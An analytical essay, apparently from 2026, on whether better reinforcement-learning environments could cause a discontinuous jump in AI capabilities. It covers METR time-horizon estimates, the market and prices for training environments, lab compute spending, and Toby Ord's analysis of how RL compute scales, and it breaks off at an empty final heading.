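Two cases are a very small sample, and whether something counts as a break depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends in the history of technology. By its measure AlexNet was no break, because its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend from the contest's two previous years. About a third of the 38 trends contained a clear jump worth at least a century of earlier progress, but AI Impacts had chosen trends that looked likely to contain one. Its thresholds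 are also much too high for judging environments, where a jump worth a single year would matter a lot.

Reasoning models could count as a third break. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls the training behind o1 a major algorithmic innovation, because o1 did far better than GPT-4o on mathematics and science problems without much more training compute. Counting it would bring the rate to about one break every seven years. Greenblatt thinks RL and reasoning models probably caused somewhat above-trend progress in 2025, but not a massive break. That seems reasonable, but it means the base rate leaves out smaller accelerations, and a gain from better environments could easily be one of those.

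Base rates don't settle much here, since readers of the two essays drew different lessons from the same history. One reader pointed out that both of Greenblatt's breaks had more to do with hardware than with algorithms, which would make them poor precedents for a break caused by better training tasks. Under *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress*, one commenter put the chance of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman AI programmers within a year or two of being scaled up at about 8% a year. Another thought 0.3% a year was closer for 2025 to 2027, because new designs take time to build into existing systems.

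### What the models of 2025 showed

A handful of model releases changed Greenblatt's mind. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes what very fast progress might have looked like: a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The models didn't come close. The table gives METR's original estimates for four of them, in minutes, and the revised estimates METR (2026) published after expanding its test from 170 to 228 tasks. Brackets show the uncertainty ranges.

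| Model | Original estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |

Anthropic's business relied heavily on coding, so it had strong reason to use any easy way of getting a large gain from RL on long software tasks. Yet both of its models in the table fell short of Greenblatt's expectations, and Opus 4 did no better than o3. Greenblatt acknowledged that Anthropic might simply be worse at RL than OpenAI.

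Greenblatt gave less weight to the evidence from xAI, which seemed to have scaled up RL a great deal without a dramatic result. Greenblatt suggested that xAI had perhaps trained inefficiently on lower-quality environments. This may well be true, but people who expect a jump give the same explanation for the whole industry.

GPT-5 was a better test, because Greenblatt published a forecast before its release and rumours suggested that OpenAI had focused it on practical software work. Its measured time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, far short of the six hours that Greenblatt had set as the threshold for a large jump. Reaching six hours would have meant two doublings from o3 when the fast recent trend predicted one, putting GPT-5 about four months ahead of that trend.

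METR's revision raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon to 3 hours and 34 minutes, above Greenblatt's median forecast of 2 hours and 45 minutes. The range around the estimate now extends to eight hours, so the estimate alone doesn't rule out a jump. But the estimate for o3 rose too, and comparing the two models is safer than relying on either number alone. In its evaluation of a later OpenAI model, METR says that the errors for different models are highly correlated, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times o3's in the original estimates and 1.8 times in the revised ones, and a jump would have required a ratio of four.

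The test was much better at detecting a jump than a slowdown. Greenblatt had noted beforehand that the difference between a two-hour and a three-hour horizon is hard to measure. GPT-5's result therefore fits both a continuing trend and mildly diminishing returns.

GPT-5 was also unusual. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent less training compute on GPT-5 than on its predecessor. OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes RL, and applied it to a smaller model. Epoch AI believes OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could under pressure from competitors. In its view, going further would have required more experiments than OpenAI had time or compute for, or post-training data it didn't have. People who expect a jump can therefore reasonably argue that GPT-5 didn't test their claim, because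 it shows what OpenAI could do with the environments it had by mid-2025, which may have been scarce.

After GPT-5, Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run, which made progress roughly 50% faster than its historical rate. The data also fitted a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to roughly the old pace. Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raised it to just under 30% after later models beat expectations.

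### Botched training runs

Another objection is that companies have handled their largest training runs badly and will progress quickly once they handle them well. Greenblatt agrees that these runs have gone badly. A company gets only one or a few attempts at its maximum scale, often on a new cluster of chips, while its staff is growing fast and release dates are close. By the time it has learned to train well at one scale, it is moving to a larger one. If companies always lose some efficiency this way, the loss is already part of the trend and will disappear only when they stop scaling up.

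Greenblatt also estimates how much a company could gain by fixing everything. The estimate uses "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra computation, so a method that halves the compute needed for a result counts as a doubling. In May 2025 Greenblatt guessed that training compute would grow 3.5-fold a year and that better algorithms were worth another 4.5-fold. Together,

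3.5 × 4.5 ≈ 16-fold a year.

If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, a fourfold gain is worth half a year, since 4 × 4 = 16. Greenblatt finds it hard to imagine a larger gain from fixing mistakes, because a company wasting more than three quarters of its compute could do better by training at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problems.

The half-year figure isn't very sensitive to these guesses. With Epoch AI's estimates of 4.5-fold annual growth in compute and threefold annual growth from algorithms, a fourfold gain is worth a little over six months. Half a year of extra progress would still slightly more than double the time horizon, at a doubling time of 170 days. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model that arrived only about four months early would have stood out from the trend in June 2026. Greenblatt's calculation is a good argument against a huge effect, but a company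 that fixed all its mistakes at once could still produce a visible jump.

The fourfold limit also doesn't apply to environments. A company with a faulty cluster can train a smaller model properly while it makes repairs, but training at a quarter of the scale doesn't fix bad tasks. So if poor environments have been holding models back, this calculation doesn't cap the gains from better ones.

### What keeps the trend going

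Steady progress needs inputs that keep growing, and Greenblatt attributes the continuing supply of advances to exponential growth in effort. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) formalize a similar idea in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and that better algorithms can't set off runaway progress without more compute. From these assumptions and the constant growth rates of compute and the time horizon from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute. In their model, if compute grew half as fast, each doubling of the horizon would take twice as long.

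One paper uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute to estimate that AI systems might reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. It describes the experimental evidence for its model as limited, and the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. But the estimate shows how much a simple extrapolation can also depend on assumptions.

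RL compute in particular had been growing at a rate that couldn't last. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* pointed out in May 2025 that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year. After that it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year, whereas tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year. Something else would then have to contribute more to keep progress at its recent rate. Better environments are an obvious candidate, so a large improvement in them might be necessary just to avoid a slowdown.

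*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, describes what could happen if nothing made up the difference. The rapid growth of 2024 and 2025 would turn out to be an aberration, progress would start to slow in 2026, and by 2027 the time horizon would again be doubling every seven months.

### Which trend?

The claim that environments only sustain the trend also depends on which trend is meant. In METR's revised data, the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, a two-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 7, 14 and 34 hours. A model with a 20-hour horizon at that point would be well above the trends since 2019 and 2023 but well below the trend since 2024. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, it was 109 days since 2024.

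The faster trends probably already include an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The pattern that best fit those three was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, after which reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI can't say how much of this was due to RL, because companies began using more RL, more inference compute and longer reasoning within the same few months.

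This is a problem for Greenblatt's argument whichever trend is used as the baseline. Compared with the trend since 2019, progress since late 2024 suggests that RL, with the environments it required, can push progress above trend. This has arguably happened once and could happen again. If the baseline is instead the trend since 2024, staying on it would take another round of gains as large as the last one. New environments could then contribute an enormous amount, and Greenblatt would still be right that they hadn't raised progress above the trend. Some people who expect a jump may therefore be predicting the same capabilities as some who expect the trend to continue.

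One reader who broadly agreed with Greenblatt warned against relying on METR's trend line, because it covered only about two years without GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose estimates are very noisy. The reader thought progress was more likely to fall below the 2024–2025 trend by 2027 than to rise above it.

Unless the trend is fixed in advance, the claim that environment gains are "priced in" can fit almost any result. Someone can credit environments with sustaining progress that stays on the trend line, or draw a steeper line if a model lands above it. Greenblatt avoided this problem with the GPT-5 forecast, and in August 2025 also predicted that the time horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's original estimate, that rate implies a horizon of about ten hours in August 2026 and two working weeks around the start of 2028.

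METR also set an upper limit when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It estimated that, if the trend didn't break, OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of at most 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. A single model's result seldom shows which trend is right. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon, for example, was 2 hours and 42 minutes, which fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends and was statistically compatible with both.

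### If the labs started late

The argument is weakest if companies began to take environments seriously only in 2025. In that case, better environments can't have driven much of the earlier progress, and the trend wouldn't yet reflect them. Greenblatt replies that the extra effort would have to be diverted from other work that was nearly as useful, so the trend would probably continue.

One reader objected that this treats AI companies like an efficient market, where nobody passes up an obviously better investment. Companies are short of skilled people and of capacity to test ideas, so they may miss large opportunities for a while. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 gives an example. Until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques then raised the return on post-training so much that, in Epoch AI's rough illustration,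 a model built with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one built with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

This is a serious problem for the premise that the alternatives are always about equally good. It also gives some idea of what happens when they aren't. When effective compute grows 16-fold a year, a tenfold saving is worth about ten months of progress. Companies quickly took advantage of it, which produced the moderately above-trend progress of 2025. A similar opportunity in environments might produce another gain of that size, which would matter a lot but be far from transformative on its own.

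Vladimir Nesov, replying to Redwood Research, argued that companies take about two years to turn a promising idea into an excellent model. He cited Anthropic, which needed a year and a half to catch up after OpenAI had shown what chatbots could do, and Google, which needed more than two years to produce a credible competitor. On that schedule, companies would learn to do RL well in 2026 or 2027. These examples mostly show how long it takes to catch up with a leader, and a company can do that without raising the best available capability. But Nesov's prediction has dates, so it is easier to check than a general claim that the real scale-up is coming.

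Greenblatt concedes that the late-start story could be true. Companies may have captured little of the value of decent environments so far, and building them may be a much better use of resources than the alternatives. Progress would then rise above the trend. Greenblatt calls this "a pretty specific hypothesis" with little support in the public evidence. It requires both conditions, because a late start doesn't matter much if environments are only slightly better than the alternatives, and much of the gain has already arrived if companies have been building good ones in quantity since 2024.

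OpenAI's description of codex-1 counts against a late start in coding. A late start is more plausible for office work. Another reader pointed out that engineers need time to connect models to programs such as Excel, Salesforce and Photoshop, and that a lot of economic value might suddenly follow once they had. The reader wasn't convinced in the end, because some spreadsheet integrations already existed and were improving gradually. METR's time horizon focuses on software, so it would be a poor guide to whether companies had already captured those gains.

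## What labs already train on and what they spend

Public information partly settles whether AI companies came late to environments. The leading labs publish little about their training tasks, but the companies that sell them environments disclose more, and some developers of open models give numbers. By the end of 2025, labs could get plenty of simple coding tasks, but environments that resemble a whole software project or a day of office work appear to have been much scarcer.

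### What people in the industry report

The most informative study of the market is Barber and Denain's, published in early 2026. They spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine more, and another four checked the results. The 18 worked at environment start-ups, frontier labs (the developers of the most capable models) and "neolabs" (newer model developers such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool). The sample was not random, and start-up founders have an interest in describing demand as strong. But buyers and sellers agreed on some important points, including the usual price of a task.

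Code and mathematics tasks were the most plentiful because RL on checkable problems started there. Mathematics tasks are easy to make, since they need a verifiable answer but often no tools. One interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking, but coding remained a major source of demand. Several people expected rapid growth in office work, although one lab researcher complained that many of the website copies on sale were too buggy to be useful. Buyers increasingly wanted longer tasks in both coding and office work, such as gathering information across several browser tabs and then submitting a finished product.

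Labs use some of the environments they buy for purposes other than RL. One is benchmarking, though an employee of one start-up estimated that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. A lab can also collect successful rollouts and train a model to imitate them, which requires only one good attempt per task. One founder said that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer this because large-scale RL is hard to run. Vendors often can't tell how a customer will use an environment, so sales are only a rough guide to how much RL labs do.

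### Basic and realistic coding environments

A basic coding environment contains one repository with one bug. The grader is a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on pieces of the code. Software can produce such environments with little human help. In their SemiAnalysis report *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) explain how this works for the public collection SWE-rebench.

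The pipeline starts with about 450,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 30,000 public repositories. It keeps those that developers accepted, that describe the problem well enough and that add or change tests. A language model reads each repository's files and writes instructions for installing the program. The pipeline then runs the tests with and without the human programmer's fix. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails without the fix, every failing test passes with it, and the fix breaks nothing that worked before. This leaves 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original pull requests.

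A related method, SWE-smith, creates bugs in working code instead of relying on real ones, for example by deleting a loop or asking a language model to insert a subtle error. It keeps a bug if it makes at least one passing test fail. Kourabi and Patel think leading labs probably combine the two methods and apply them to private code as well. They believe demand is so high that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just for their repositories.

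A realistic coding environment reproduces more of the job. It might combine a repository with an issue tracker, a code editor, a browser and a copy of Slack. Halfway through the task, a simulated colleague could ask for a different feature, and the model would have to work out which parts of its code to keep. Such environments are harder to produce automatically, because a pull request records the finished code but little of the discussion and changes of plan that led to it.

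### What open developers disclose

DeepSeek has published some of the most concrete information. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes searching millions of bug reports and matching pull requests on GitHub and using an AI agent to turn them into working environments. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained the model on 24,667 of the resulting coding tasks. If "millions" means at least two million, at most about 1.2% of the candidates were used in training.

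Another agent generated 1,827 environments for more general work, including the tools, tasks and solutions. DeepSeek took the task instructions from the internet or had models write them, and used no requests from users.

The available figures count quite different things:

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kourabi and Patel, on SWE-rebench | 21,336 | Bug-fixing tasks in a public collection |
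| Kourabi and Patel, on DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24,667 | Coding tasks used in training |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 | Environments that an AI agent generated |
| Kourabi and Patel, on Kimi | More than 10,000 | Instances that can run at the same time |
| *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) | Hundreds of thousands per cluster | Sandboxes running at the same time |

The last two rows are easy to misread. A sandbox is an isolated computer system that can run one rollout, and many sandboxes may hold copies of the same task. If a lab used 300,000 sandboxes to make 64 attempts at each task, it would be training on fewer than 4,700 tasks at a time. DeepSeek also uses its sandboxes to evaluate models. The V4 figure is good evidence that DeepSeek can run a great deal of RL, but not that it has hundreds of thousands of different environments.

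DeepSeek also reports training V4 across many domains. It first uses RL to train a separate specialist model in each, then trains a single model to imitate more than ten of them. On tasks that simple tests can't score, the model judges attempts against a written list of criteria, and DeepSeek uses RL to improve its judging too. So by mid-2026 an open developer was training on much more than bug fixes, although this doesn't show how good or realistic its environments were in each domain.

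### What a billion dollars buys

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task might cost $20,000, but that was rare. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, while one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack at around $300,000. The more expensive copy can still be good value if it supports many tasks. With 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

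Contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter. One neolab researcher had seen contracts for $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder said seven figures or more a quarter was common. Two founders independently said exclusive rights make an environment four to five times as expensive.

These prices are low for the leading labs. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, its web-browsing assistant. Five hundred copies at $20,000 each would have cost $10 million, and OpenAI can reuse them to train later models.

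The largest reported budget is Anthropic's. In September 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, or five million at $200. Training on five million tasks would cost about $12 billion, at the roughly $2,400 of compute per task that Mechanize's founders estimated. Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The $2,400 estimate is based on customer prices, and a lab would pay less, but a billion-dollar budget still makes more sense if much of it pays for difficult tasks, elaborate copies of software and exclusive rights.

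A billion dollars a year is enough for a very large collection of short tasks, but well short of what the most ambitious version of the scale-up would need. The Mechanize founders estimated how much practice a GPT-3 moment for RL would take, and their estimate works out to about 300,000 tasks if each takes a person a month. Even at $20,000 each, these would cost $6 billion, and carefully made ones might well cost more.

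### Environments and compute

Barber and Denain compare Anthropic's $1 billion for environments with the $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026, about twice its 2025 figure. Environments look like a small expense by that comparison, though Anthropic is the smaller company. The OpenAI projection soon went out of date. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports a later plan to spend $32 billion on model training in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027.

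OpenAI's accounts contain a confusingly similar number. TechSpot reports that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. The 2025 total covers all its research, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing power. The Microsoft payment is roughly in line with Barber and Denain's figure for research compute in 2025.

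A better comparison for Anthropic's environment budget is its own compute spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down that spending using the company's autumn 2026 filing for a stock-market listing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. If Anthropic spent its $1 billion environment budget evenly over the year, it spent $500 million on environments in that half, about 8% of the $5.93 billion. The breakdown has no separate line for data or environments, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic spent the money.

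The same estimate was at least $1.20 billion for the first half of 2025, so this part of Anthropic's compute bill grew about fivefold in a year. An environment budget that stayed at $1 billion would have shrunk rapidly relative to that spending.

On these figures, Anthropic could have tripled its environment budget while raising the combined cost of environments and research compute by only about 16%. If good environments were readily available and likely to produce a jump, this would be an obvious choice. Labs may hold back because extra environments aren't worth much to them, or because vendors can't supply many more at an acceptable quality. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees blamed quality control. If they are right, money alone won't produce a sudden scale-up, but low spending also doesn't show that labs have exhausted the gains.

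### The market in 2026

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment vendors in January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. They describe Anthropic as an aggressive buyer that works with more than a dozen vendors and is often a new vendor's first customer. They believe OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and is building its own team to avoid paying vendors' margins. Google started with less post-training, probably using less than 5% as much compute on it for Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pretraining. But Google owns programs such as Docs and Sheets, so it doesn't need to build copies of them.

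Demand continued to shift towards RL during the year. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an executive at Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL by February, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This figure is a share of one company's work, not a measure of growth in total demand. Scale is also unusual because several labs had mostly stopped hiring it after Meta absorbed much of the business.

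Revenue at other companies suggests the market did grow substantially. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade tasks, reached annualized revenue of $2 billion in 2026, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). In July it agreed to buy Deeptune, which makes simulated workplaces and had raised $43 million four months earlier. Insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the investors in Bespoke Labs, another environment company, according to Dina's *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (2026).

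Halluminate, a start-up that builds environments for financial work, had nine employees in October 2026. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reports annualized revenue in the mid-eight figures, or roughly $50 million, and says that four of the top five American labs with closed models are customers. At $2,000 a task, that would be 25,000 tasks a year. Nine people could hardly write that many by hand, so Halluminate presumably charges much more or relies heavily on outside experts and automation.

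Vendor revenue is a poor measure of how many environments labs have. Much of it comes from other kinds of training data, such as written answers and ratings, and it excludes environments that labs build themselves. Revenue estimates for private companies also vary a lot. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion, while *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article from The Verge, puts it at $870 million.

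Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, which summarizes a Forbes investigation, reports that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. This figure also covers all kinds of data, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that there is no separate estimate for environments. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that investigated the trade in November 2026, found at least nine American vendors with Chinese customers. One of them, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China, while Mercor gets only about 2%.

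Vendors can sell extra copies of an environment at almost no cost, and they have reason to sell them quickly because the environment loses value as models improve. Chinese labs have reportedly bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI, which spares them the expense of finding out which ones are bad. Because several labs may have paid for the same environment, total sales overstate the variety in use. Resale mainly helps labs that are behind catch up and does less to improve the most capable models.

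### Where environments are still thin

Basic coding environments are close to saturated. By December 2025, DeepSeek could automatically turn old pull requests into tens of thousands of tasks. The best models probably have little left to learn from many of the simple ones. Redwood Research reported in 2026 that models could often complete even very large software tasks when the results were easy to verify. Another hundred thousand single-bug tasks would therefore do little to improve a leading lab's models unless the tasks were much harder than the existing ones.

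Labs have had some realistic coding environments since at least 2025, and vendors build more every year, but the published counts don't distinguish a repository with one bug from a project with colleagues and changing requirements. Labs probably lack tasks that require judgment more than they lack long ones, since even a month-long task is fairly easy to grade if it has a complete specification and good tests.

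Labs appear to train less on office work, despite the growth in spending. In August 2026, Halluminate tested seven frontier models on 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition, written by finance professionals and based on real deals. In one task, the model had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal kept changing. Models often relied on outdated information or left out required changes, and the best average score was 51%. Halluminate sells environments that target these weaknesses, so it had a commercial interest in finding them. But scores in this range also suggest that the tasks are neither trivial nor impossible for current models, which makes similar tasks promising for RL.

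Such environments may not remain useful for long. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that the company's environments have to double in complexity roughly every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models. This is a vendor's estimate, and "complexity" can mean longer rollouts, harder reasoning or just more files. But if Wu is roughly right, some of the increase in spending since 2025 has gone towards replacing environments that no longer improved models.

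## How much capability each increase in RL compute buys

New environments are worth buying only if training on them improves a model enough to justify the cost of both the environments and the computation. Outsiders can't easily measure that return, because labs publish few training curves and often leave the numbers off those they do. The best-known estimate, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is pessimistic, and it is the main argument for expecting diminishing returns.

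### From OpenAI's charts to a million-fold increase

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One plotted the score against RL compute, and the other against inference compute, the computation a finished model spends on answering. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and covered roughly a hundredfold range.

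Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compared the two slopes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute took the score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute took it only from about 33% to 66%, or a little over 16 points for each tenfold increase. RL therefore needed about twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes

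- 10² = 100 times as much inference compute, or
- 10⁴ = 10,000 times as much RL compute.

OpenAI's chart for o3 has nearly the same slope. The score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. That range covers the training of both o1 and o3.

By the same rule, ten times the RL compute should improve performance as much as about three times (√10) the inference compute. Ord checked this on finished models. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. On a programming test and a science test, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This second comparison is weaker evidence because Ord had no published figure for GPT-5's RL compute and could say only that the result would fit another tenfold increase.

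Ord then asked how much more RL compute would match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier estimates, one of them by Epoch AI, suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Since it takes a hundredfold increase in RL compute to match each tenfold increase in inference, the same gain would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

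The million-fold figure is much less certain than the slopes, because its exponent is the product of two rough ratios. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the figure would be 10^4.5, or about 30,000-fold. If RL and inference scaled equally well, it would be 1,000-fold.

Ord attributes the shallow slope to how little information RL gives a model to learn from. An essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of RL than per hour of pretraining. But a constant inefficiency can't explain a shallow slope, as a reader pointed out under the forum version of Ord's analysis, *How well does RL scale*. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute to teach a model the same thing, its curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic axis but keep its slope, so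 the inefficiency must grow as training goes on.

Ord's reply shows how that could happen. In DeepSeek's published R1 results, the model's answers grew steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the length of an answer grows in proportion to the number of training steps *n*, total compute *C* grows with the square of *n*:

C ∝ n², so log n = ½ log C.

A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps. If every tenfold increase in steps brings the same gain, each tenfold increase in compute brings half the gain it would if answers stayed the same length. This could account for much of the gap, though Ord was tentative about it. If so, keeping answers short during training might narrow it.

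### What the next tenfold increase costs

Even with such a shallow slope, scaling up RL was an efficient way to improve models at first because labs were using so little compute for it. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses *r* units, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by (1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r).

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after | Total multiplied by |
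|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| From 10% to equal | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| From equal to 10 times | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| From 10 to 100 times | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

On Ord's slope, every row gives the same improvement, which would otherwise require about three times as much computation for every answer. To get it, a lab spends 9% more on training in the first row, but has to multiply its whole training budget by five and a half in the third.

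Ord estimated that by October 2025 the industry had increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. The industry can't repeat that increase. xAI trained Grok 4 at a site with 200,000 chips, and Ord calculates that using a million times as much computation would require building a million more sites of that size. He thought labs might manage one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 before further scaling became expensive.

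How close labs were to that point depends on RL's share of training compute, which they rarely disclose. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for R1-Zero's RL, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that its RL compute had already caught up with its pretraining compute. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that point but were probably close.

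Guesses about how much compute o3's RL used differ widely. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in May 2025, guessed that it had used about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining, and that companies had enough compute for about 30 times more. Ord reported that many people believed o3's RL had used much less compute than its pretraining. The public evidence hasn't improved much since. Epoch AI writes that there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate how fast it is growing. So outsiders can't say with any confidence which row of the table applies to 2026 models.

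Labs may also have good reason to put more than half of their compute into RL. Another of Ord's readers argued that pretraining and RL are only partial substitutes, because RL teaches some skills that models can't pick up from text, and every new environment adds to those skills. A lab might then sensibly use 70% of its compute for RL even if pretraining improved everything else more per unit of compute. AIME scores wouldn't reflect most of the benefit from those added skills.

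### Objections to the slopes

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is the most direct reply to Ord. Epoch AI agrees that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers, but is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure because Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and all the RL curves come from one company's results on competition mathematics. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost.

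Better algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which an improved training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If labs could double the slope in OpenAI's charts, RL would scale as well as inference, and Ord's million-fold increase in RL compute would shrink to a thousand-fold. But the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, and GRPO may differ too much from OpenAI's methods for the comparison to hold. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) reports that several employees of leading labs had described GRPO as far behind what the labs use. Some of the improvement may therefore already be reflected in OpenAI's charts.

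The most important objection for environments is that better tasks could also make the slope steeper. Epoch AI thinks this has probably happened since o3. The reader who questioned Ord's explanation gives a plausible mechanism. A model that keeps practicing on a limited set of tasks increasingly learns things that help only on those tasks, so further training improves its score elsewhere by less. While RL was cheap, labs could add compute more easily than good tasks. As compute becomes the larger expense, it makes sense to spend more on tasks, and the slope should recover somewhat. The reader guessed that RL would eventually need 1.5 to 2 tenfold increases for each one in pretraining, where Ord's figures imply three. A gain the size of a GPT generation would then take between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much RL compute.

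If this is right, Ord's slopes partly reflect a shortage of good tasks. That strengthens the case for investing in environments, but it isn't strong evidence for a jump, because the next tenfold increase in RL compute still costs far more than the earlier ones did, even if a lab gets more capability for the money.

Greenblatt's forecast from May 2025 sounds more optimistic than Ord's, but they disagree mostly about how much each tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance. Greenblatt expected performance on measures such as agentic software engineering to keep rising roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute for at least two or three more tenfold increases, which is the same shape as in OpenAI's charts. He also thought progress might slow once RL had used up the available compute. A constant gain per tenfold increase could mean 15 points on a test that stops at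 100%, or a constant number of doublings of the time horizon, which would be far more impressive.

Comparing slopes can also undervalue RL, because more inference compute eventually stops helping and RL can raise the level at which that happens. Epoch AI notes that RL has enabled models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. Ord accepts that RL lets models reason for longer, but argues that developers then have to pay for it every time someone uses the model.

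Those costs fall quickly. To score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold over those eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but warns that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

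Greenblatt doesn't seem to have published a full reply to Ord, but Epoch AI credits him with arguing that even the initial cost of a new capability should be compared with what people would charge for the same work. This is a good answer for software projects, but it helps less with ordinary chatbots, for which many subscribers pay under a dollar a day. Ord doubts that most consumers would ever pay more than about $10.

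### Curves that level off

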